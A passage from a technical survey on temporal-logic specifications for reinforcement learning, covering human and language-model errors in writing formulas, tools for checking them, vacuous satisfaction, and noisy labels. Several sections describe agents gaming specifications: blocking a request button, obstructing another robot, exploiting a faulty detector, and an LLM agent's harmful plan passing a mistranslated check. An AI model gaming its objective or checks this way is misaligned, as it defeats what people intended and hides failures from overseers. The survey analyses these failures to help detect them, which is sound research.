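The other main test required counting, which a finite automaton can do only up to a fixed limit. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then another n times, for a score of n. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and n = 1 in the fifth, for an average of about 7.4. CyclER reached 2, using an automaton with 137 states that could count to 15. That limit did not lower its score, because each errand takes at least 18 steps and an episode lasts 400, so no agent could exceed n = 11.

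The predictor may not fully explain this result. Brozovich and colleagues also gave much more weight to the most successful runs during training. Without this weighting, Actor-Predictor averaged 1 point, the same as a standard algorithm with no predictor. They didn't try the weighting with that standard algorithm, so we don't know how well the weighting would have worked without the predictor. The predictor's network type also mattered, since two other common types averaged about 0.2 points.

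Unlike the agents in SpecRLBench, Actor-Predictor has to train a new actor for each formula. Brozovich and colleagues reused a predictor from one robot task while training a new actor on a related one. This used less memory during training than starting both networks from scratch, but the new actor earned 0.098, compared with 0.108.

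## Tests of whether people and language models write the formula they mean

Temporal-logic researchers wrote the formulas given to the benchmark's agents. A warehouse owner would have to write a formula, or at least check someone else's, and the robot would learn the wrong task if the formula contained a mistake. Several groups have tested how often people and language models make such mistakes.

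### Errors in writing and reading LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted.

In the first of four rounds, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions about LTL and answered each other's. The researchers used the most revealing questions to test 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The table shows how often their translations were wrong.

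| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing was about twice as error-prone as reading, even though the formulas were short. The most common writing error was leaving out "always". In the warehouse, a designer who writes ¬o instead of G ¬o forbids collisions only at the first step.

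For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested four groups. Two classes that had recently studied LTLf, the version of LTL for runs that end, got 21% and 25% of their formulas wrong. Participants at a specialist symposium on LTLf got 34% wrong, although they were short of time and answered only a random selection of the questions. Students on an embedded-systems course got 66% wrong before their lecture on LTL and 63% wrong on a harder test after it.

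Some of these errors make a formula far stricter than its author intended. To say that red can't stay on for three states in a row, several beginners wrote G ¬(X X X red). They thought X X X red described three red states, but it describes only the state three steps ahead, so their formula bans red from step 3 onwards.

Other mistakes come from switching between infinite and finite runs. The formula G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red)) makes red blink forever once it comes on. In a finite run, each red state still requires another two steps later, so the run can satisfy the formula only if red never comes on. Seven answers wrongly described the formula as allowing red to blink in a finite run.

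These participants had no software to check what their formulas meant, and the questions had no practical context. An engineer with a real robot and a simulator might catch more errors.

### Two errors and the trajectories that reveal them

Suppose a designer wants the office robot to get coffee (c) and then go to the office (o). The correct formula is F (c ∧ F o). The formula F c ∧ F o requires both visits but not their order, so an agent can satisfy it by going to the office first and never bringing the coffee back. Participants in the 2022 study made this mistake in a longer formula, writing (x U y) ∧ F z when they needed x U (y ∧ F z).

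The second error is about "until". In LTL, φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually, but many people think φ can continue forever instead. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 had this misconception, as did two of the researchers. They were thinking of a different operator, "weak until", written φ W ψ and defined as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

A designer might want a robot to stay docked until its battery is full, and to remain docked if the charger is broken. One trajectory is enough to expose each error:

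| Intended formula | Formula written | Trajectory | Intended formula | Written formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (c ∧ F o) | F c ∧ F o | Office at step 1, coffee machine at step 2, then no further movement | false | true |
| docked W full | docked U full | Docked forever with a broken charger | true | false |

With the first mistake, the formula accepts a robot that never delivers, and with the second, it rejects one that behaves as intended. If the charger never works, every policy violates docked U full, so the agent can't learn anything from whether its runs succeed.

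"Until" also misleads people about what happens after the condition is met. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". In English this suggests that the motor then stops, but the formula `on U destination` also allows it to keep running.

### Judging whether a specification guarantees success

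A person who receives a finished specification needs to know whether a robot that obeys it will do the job. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether 62 people could judge this in a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who stood still. Each participant saw 30 specifications in signal temporal logic, each with a starting position, and chose one of three answers for each: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plans that meet it lose.

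Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, a team that fetches the flag and brings it home satisfies F flag ∧ F home, but so does a team that starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there.

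People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only source of difficulty.

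Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* by testing active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, but neither version differed significantly from a condition without active learning.

These results undermine a common argument for temporal logic, that people can read a formula and see what a robot will do. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors. A program, rather than a person, could check the capture-the-flag specifications, but somebody would first have to define winning correctly in a form the program can use.

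### Comparing formulas with rewards

These studies can't show whether formulas or rewards are easier to write, because none of them asked people to write both for the same tasks. In Booth and colleagues' study of reward design, 53% of participants submitted a faulty reward function, while the students in the 2022 LTL study got 47% of their formulas wrong. These error rates aren't comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. Booth and colleagues' participants also had an hour and could train agents to test their rewards, while the LTL students answered a series of short questions without such help.

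Formulas and rewards differ more clearly in how a designer can find a mistake. A designer can see that F c ∧ F o is wrong by checking it against the trajectory in the table, without training an agent or knowing the building. In Booth and colleagues' study, the reward that made an agent drink forever ranked states sensibly, so a designer could find its fault only by comparing total rewards over many steps in a particular grid, or by training an agent and watching it.

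### Translation by language models

A designer can also describe the task in English and have a language model write the formula. An early system, *nl2spec* (2023), shows which part of the description produced which part of the formula, so users can correct one part without rewriting the rest.

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) introduced Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into temporal-logic formulas. One such command is to go to a shop at least twice, but only after the bank. Lang2LTL handled places in 21 cities without retraining, and a physical robot used it to follow 52 commands in two indoor environments. It needed a map with information about the landmarks in each case.

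In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) separated the logic from the details of the environment by replacing specific propositions with placeholders. "Go to the bank, then the shop" and "lift the box, then the lid" would have the same structure. They trained models on 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports that translation systems had near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. On the paper's own benchmark, the systems reliably got the logical structure right but struggled with grounding, the step of connecting words to the right propositions in a particular environment. A system might correctly produce F (a ∧ F b) but connect "the shelf by the door" to the wrong shelf.

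Requirements from real engineering projects can also be hard to translate because they leave timing unstated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements (44%) from two aerospace systems. In one case, the model's formula required an output to be set as soon as the system entered a certain mode, which the requirement did not mention. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure probably understates what current models can do.

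*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. The models succeeded less often when formulas were larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators, or needed automata with more states. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect.

Sometimes the English requirement is unclear. The "hard" test set from nl2spec includes "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that no version of its system produced the expected formula for this requirement, and that its researchers could not work out what the English meant even after seeing that formula.

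Developers also use temporal logic to check the plans of language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A survey of this work, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), reports that language models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. But it found no study in which they got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

A wrong formula is especially dangerous here because a checking program may report no violations in a harmful plan. Suppose a user tells an agent not to pay a bill without confirmation, and a model translates this as G (pay → F confirm). An agent that pays first and gets confirmation afterwards passes the check. The formula ¬pay W confirm would rule this out, while still allowing the agent never to pay if the user never confirms.

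### Checking a formula against the intention

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models write short explanations of which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses. The paper also discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. These aids are meant for people who can't read LTL, but a model that mistranslates a requirement may repeat the error in its explanation. Siu and colleagues' participants also did no better with English text than with formulas.

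Another check compares two formulas, A and B, by having a program search for a trajectory that satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A. If neither can be satisfied, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different. Otherwise, the program can produce a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. Researchers use equivalence tests to score translations against a reference formula. A designer usually has no reference formula, but can look at the trajectory and decide whether it should satisfy the specification.

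Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK around this idea:

1. A language model, or another source, supplies several candidate formulas.
2. The tool groups equivalent candidates together.
3. It shows the user two trajectories at a time, chosen where possible because the remaining candidates disagree about them. The user accepts or rejects each one, or marks it as unsure.
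4. The tool normally drops a candidate after two disagreements with the user, so a single slip doesn't eliminate the right formula.
5. It stops when one candidate with enough support remains, or none.

Suppose the task is "red is on in exactly one state". A common wrong answer is F (red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires red to be on in some state and off in every later one, but allows it to be on earlier too. The correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). If red is on at steps 0 and 2 only, the wrong formula is true and the correct one is false. A user who knows no LTL can see that red was on twice and reject the trajectory.

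Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on three LTL tasks with 50 people recruited online, who were not expected to know the logic. The candidate formulas came from participants in the two misconception studies, who had some training in LTL. PICK users reached the right formula 56% of the time, while participants in the two studies had written it 43% and 44% of the time. Most of the advantage came from the "exactly one state" task, and the differences on the other two tasks were not statistically significant.

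This comparison favours PICK, because its users chose from lists that always included the right formula, while the earlier participants had to write one themselves. The study also had no group that chose an LTL formula directly from the list.

When the researchers tested PICK on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, they did include such a group, who chose from a list of candidates. In one task, 22% of the list group were right, compared with 60% to 72% of PICK users, who judged examples. In another, every candidate was wrong. Only 26% of the list group recognised this, while 66% to 70% of PICK users rejected all the candidates. The benefit was smaller or absent on the other two tasks.

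Examples can help experts too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations into signal temporal logic. The researchers used STL Debugger, which generates examples so that users can compare a formula's meaning with what they intended, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

### Learning a formula from demonstrations

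Another option is to show the robot what to do and have a program infer the formula, but many formulas fit the same demonstrations. If a person guides the office robot to the coffee machine and then to the office, the trajectory satisfies F (c ∧ F o), F c ∧ F o and F o. It also satisfies "never enter the kitchen" if the route avoided the kitchen. The program can't tell from successful runs alone which features mattered, so it also needs examples of failure or an assumption about which formulas are likely.

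Even labelled examples of both kinds may not be enough to identify the intended formula. If the longest example has 50 steps, "eventually b" and "b within 50 steps" are true of the same examples. Adding longer examples doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a later deadline. Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) studied when a finite set of examples can single out one LTL formula. For finite runs, they identified exactly which restricted versions of LTL, defined by the operators they allow, make this possible.

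Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, limit the size of the formulas their program considers. The program keeps every formula that fits the answers so far, then asks about a trajectory on which two of them disagree. In their example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else:

G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)).

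At one point the program's best candidate is G (pickup → F X deliver), which allows two pickups before one delivery. The program shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, and the user rejects it, which rules out that formula. The program reaches the right formula after 16 labelled sequences if the user also gives it a hint in English that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

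Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every formula, usually by asking fewer than seven questions after seeing ten initial examples. But a simulated teacher answered the questions, and a real person will sometimes answer wrongly. Because the program discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, one mistake can remove the right formula.

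A robot can also learn to behave correctly before settling on one formula. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table. The robot assigned a probability to each candidate formula and updated the probabilities as they taught it. It set the table correctly in every test, although the median similarity between its final probability distribution and the true formula was only 0.83. The formulas that were still possible could differ on which behavior is correct in a situation that the tests did not include.

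## Controllers that satisfy a formula in an unwanted way

A designer who reads a formula correctly can still overlook some of the ways to satisfy it. Suppose an office robot must answer every request for coffee:

G (request → F grant)

People make requests by pressing a button in the corridor, and the robot answers each request with probability 0.95. With 20 requests in a day, it answers all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it parks in front of the button instead, nobody can make a request, and the formula is true with probability 1. An agent that maximises satisfaction probability should therefore block the button.

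### Vacuous satisfaction

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A system that never receives a request therefore satisfies the formula, however it would have responded to one. Engineers who verify hardware and software call this vacuous satisfaction, and in their work it usually happens by accident. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a modelling error that prevents requests from occurring, which can hide faults in how the system responds.

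Beer and colleagues devised an efficient test for vacuity, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more kinds of formula. Under their definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result, whatever one puts in its place. If the part occurs only once, one replacement is enough: "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. For the coffee robot, this gives two useful checks:

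- Replacing "F grant" with "false" gives G (request → false), which means G ¬request. If the robot satisfies this too, no request ever occurs.
- Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant. If the robot satisfies this too, it keeps bringing coffee whether or not anyone asks.

A model checker can run these checks automatically. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for computer chips, restates a theorem that the time needed is at most roughly the time for one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

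The same replacement works with probabilities. Suppose a trained robot satisfies the coffee formula in 99% of runs and G ¬request in 98%. Only 2% of runs contain a request, and the robot answers every request in only half of those runs. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 99% about how well the robot delivers coffee.

An engineer without a model can look for vacuity in test runs. The 2016 work on physical systems describes how to do this by removing transitions from the formula's automaton. If the engineer removes the transition for a request and every test still passes, none of the tests contained a request.

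Some vacuous results are harmless. A building that never catches fire vacuously satisfies "if there is a fire, everyone eventually gets out". Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a long time to check. For a learning agent, it matters most whether the agent caused the vacuity. One way to find out is to compare what happens with the robot on and off. If people press the button 20 times a day when the robot is off and never when it is on, the robot is probably preventing them.

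Language-model agents have a similar problem when a program decides whether they have finished a task. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that these programs are usually hand-written commands or test suites, for which no automatic vacuity check exists. For example, a test command might report no failures because it found no tests to run. Commercial model checkers, by contrast, routinely check for vacuity.

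### Winning by breaking the assumptions

Blocking the button is a simple case of a wider problem. Many specifications have the form A → G, where A is an assumption about how the environment behaves and G is the guarantee that the controller must deliver if A holds (not the temporal operator "always"). The assumption is often necessary because no controller can succeed in every possible environment. But a controller can also satisfy the specification by making A false, even if it doesn't deliver G.

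*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows this in a six-cell maze. A robot shares the maze with a moving obstacle, which is another robot with an unknown program.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | Empty | Obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | Empty | Robot's goal and starting cell |

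Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the robot and the obstacle both have to use the middle column to change rows. The robot must keep visiting both of its goals, which would be impossible if the obstacle stopped in the middle forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting both of its own goals.

The intended solution is for the robot and the obstacle to take turns in the middle. Majumdar and colleagues instead got a blocking controller from slugs, a standard tool for computing controllers from formulas. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot drives into the middle and stays there. If the obstacle reaches the upper row, the robot parks on the obstacle's lower goal and never leaves.

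| Controller | Obstacle keeps visiting its goals (A) | Robot keeps visiting its goals (G) | A → G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes turns, with an obstacle that cooperates | true | true | true |
| Blocks the obstacle | false | false | true |

Requiring A ∧ G would not help, because an uncooperative obstacle could make A false by itself, and then no controller could guarantee success.

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called non-conflictingness: after every finite history the controller allows, the obstacle must still be able to continue in some way that satisfies its assumption. A robot parked permanently on the obstacle's goal violates this condition. Like "always be able to return to the charger", the condition concerns what could happen, so no extra LTL formula can express it.

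Their algorithm works backwards from the robot's goals. The standard algorithm treats positions from which the robot can make progress towards its goal and positions from which it can keep the obstacle away from the obstacle's goal forever as equally good. The new algorithm adds another nested calculation, so that while the robot is waiting for the obstacle, its position counts as winning only if some continuation still leads to the robot's goal. The controller then always chooses moves that bring the robot closer to that goal, so only the obstacle can cause delay.

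This is enough if the robot can't keep achieving its goals forever unless the obstacle also achieves its own. Otherwise, the designer adds the obstacle's neglected goals to the robot's list.

The worst-case running time grows at the same rate as before, but the controllers in the experiments were larger and took longer to compute:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard controller | Non-conflicting controller |
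|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every standard controller in the table blocks the obstacle. Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is simple. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze needed 3,926 states and the new one needed 6,000.

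The method assumes that the obstacle can use whatever opening the robot leaves. If the obstacle must return to its lower corner to recharge before it can reach the upper one, the robot may still be in its way. The algorithm also needs a complete map of the possible moves, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks. An engineer training such an agent can at least measure how often A holds, separately from A → G, and compare that with how often it holds when the robot is inactive, as before.

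### Errors in the labelling function

A formula can also be true of the labels and false of the world. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "goal reached" with a small, independent probability p at each step. Under F goal, one false report is enough, and the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| False reports per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
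| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Endless tasks are even more sensitive to detector errors. If the detector for checkpoint b sometimes reports b when the agent isn't there, it will do so infinitely often in an endless run, so "always eventually b" appears true for every policy, including one that never visits b. If the detector also sometimes misses b, "eventually always b" appears false for every policy. In both cases, every policy has the same measured probability of satisfying the formula, so the agent can't learn which policies are better.

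Real detectors tend to make more mistakes in some places than in others, and training can lead an agent to those places. For example, a detector might be perfect in 199 of a building's 200 positions, but in the last one a reflection causes a false "goal reached" 20% of the time. A test on random positions would find an error rate of one in 1,000. But an agent that stands at the reflection for 20 steps gets a false report with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the real goal is hard to reach, training will favour going to the reflection instead.

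Even a positive report from a good detector can be weak evidence. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time both when coffee is present and when it isn't. Only two of the building's 108 cells have a coffee machine. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot has really found coffee is

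(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

### Experiments with noisy labels

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) study agents that must estimate their progress through a reward machine from unreliable labels. (This is a different group from Li, Vasile and Belta, who trained the toast robot.) In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from worthless pyrite and has only an estimate of how likely each cell is to contain gold.

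A simple method treats a label as true if its probability is at least 50%. A robot using this method often dug in a nearby cell that it rated 60% likely to contain gold but that actually contained pyrite, then went straight to the depot. Another method tracks a probability for each state of the reward machine but treats every reading as independent. A robot using that method dug repeatedly in the same places. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, the robot's estimated probability of having obtained gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten, although the true probability is still 30%.

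The same two methods failed in other ways elsewhere:

- A delivery vehicle had to avoid running a red light, but its camera faced only forwards. The agent that used the 50% rule reversed through the junction. It couldn't see the light, and since red was less likely than not, it assumed it had done nothing wrong.
- A cleaning robot had to finish three kitchen chores, each of which had a one-third chance of being done already. The agent that treated readings as independent stayed outside the kitchen. After t steps there, it put the probability that a given chore was done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or 98% after ten steps.

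These agents went wrong because they chose their actions using a bad estimate of their own progress. They were not rewarded for false labels, because the rewards during training came from the correct ones.

Li and colleagues got much better results by training a neural network to predict the reward machine's state from the whole history. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds no information. In all four test environments, agents using these predictions did about as well as agents with perfect labels. In three of them, Li and colleagues first trained the network on 2,000 recorded episodes that included the correct machine states. The network also needs retraining for each new reward machine, and it may predict poorly if some transitions are rare in the data.

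Parac and colleagues train agents that learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their reward at each step is the increase in the estimated probability of success, minus any increase in the estimated probability of failure. An agent can therefore earn reward from a false label. With the 99% sensors and one office in the building, a false coffee report followed by a false office report raises the estimated probability of a delivery from almost zero to about 31%.

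In an experiment with several noisy sensors, such errors gradually raised the estimated probability of success during each run, which could end the run before the robot had delivered anything. The learned reward machine did better than a correct hand-written one because its estimate rose more slowly. A reward machine that matches the task exactly is therefore not always the best choice when sensors are noisy.

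When only the sensors needed early in the task were noisy, agents with learned machines did about as well at 90% sensor accuracy as agents with hand-written ones. At 80%, they did worse on the hardest office task, which was to visit four places in order. In a separate test of task length at 80% accuracy, performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The agents learn from error-free records of successful runs, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

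Li and colleagues assume that rewards are correct during training, and Parac and colleagues assume that someone, such as a human supervisor, knows whether each training run succeeded.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Even perfect labels cover only the propositions the designer chose. If the warehouse robot reaches the target without hitting anything but leaves tracks of wet paint across the floor, F g ∧ G ¬o is still true. No other formula built from g and o could forbid just the tracks, because a run with tracks has the same labels at every step as an otherwise identical run without them.

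A general ban on changing anything would prevent the problem with the paint, but it would also stop the robot from moving boxes. The designer could instead penalize every change the robot makes other than moving the boxes. The robot would then need a way to detect changes, and the designer would have to decide how to weigh the penalties against finishing the task.

The same decision arises when many runs satisfy the formula but people prefer some of them, for example because they use less energy. One reply is to subtract a weighted cost from the satisfaction probability. In this invented example, each of three weights selects a different policy:

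| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Energy used | Score at weight 0.0001 | Score at weight 0.001 | Score at weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.99 | 100 | **0.980** | 0.890 | −0.010 |
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 20 | 0.978 | **0.960** | 0.780 |
| Hasty | 0.90 | 10 | 0.899 | 0.890 | **0.800** |

So the designer is tuning weights again, as in the CyclER experiments.

Ranking the objectives removes the need to choose a weight. The agent first maximises satisfaction probability and considers energy only to break ties. Here it would choose the careful policy, which uses five times as much energy as the ordinary one to raise that probability by one percentage point. Exact ties are also rare when an agent has to estimate probabilities from samples, so the designer must say how small a difference to ignore. The designer could instead set a minimum probability, such as 0.95, and choose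 the policy that uses the least energy while meeting it, which here is the ordinary policy.

### When no run can satisfy the whole formula

Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit anything, must deliver its box and must always stay in its lane, but a fallen shelf blocks the lane. Every policy now has a satisfaction probability of 0, so this objective gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another. A minimal-violation approach instead compares how badly each option breaks each rule:

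| Option | Collisions | Missed deliveries | Steps outside the lane | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past the shelf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive round it | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The last column uses penalties of 10 for a collision, 5 for a missed delivery and 1 for each step outside the lane. With these weights, the robot waits forever. If the designer instead ranks the rules, with avoiding collisions first and lane-keeping last, the robot drives around the shelf. But a strict ranking would also let it spend 600 steps outside its lane to deliver one box.

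A designer can also relax the formula until the robot can satisfy it, an approach the 2016 work on physical systems mentions in robot motion planning. In the warehouse, "always stay in the lane" could become "leave the lane for at most six steps". People can read and check the new rule before the robot follows it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for a "minimally violating" controller when every winning controller must interfere with the environment, but leave this for future work.

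### Comparison with reward gaming

Some of these failures resemble the boat, bicycle and brick cases, but a formula removes only some of the causes:

| Failure | Does a formula remove it? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the same reward repeatedly, like the boat and the bicycle | Yes, if satisfaction is the objective, but progress rewards can bring it back | Compare the reward with how often runs satisfy the formula |
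| Measuring the wrong thing, like the flipped brick | No | Compare the labels with what really happened |
| Preventing the condition of an "if … then" rule | No | Replace parts of the formula and check again |
| Breaking an assumption about the environment | No | Measure how often the assumption holds |
| Causing damage that no proposition describes | No | Have people watch the runs |

The boat's behaviour would violate "eventually finish the race" however many targets it hit. A reward function can also encourage an agent to prevent requests, for example by penalising every unanswered one. The formula's advantage is that its parts are explicit, so a program can find the condition "request" and test whether it ever occurs, without any information about coffee. Hand-written reward code has no standard structure that would let a program do the same for any task.

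Labelling errors and missing propositions are as hard to find as they are with rewards, because checking the formula does not test the labels. Engineers have to test the labels separately, and should do so on the trained agent's own runs, because a test on random positions would put the detector's error rate at 0.1%, even though the detector is wrong 20% of the time at the position with the reflection.
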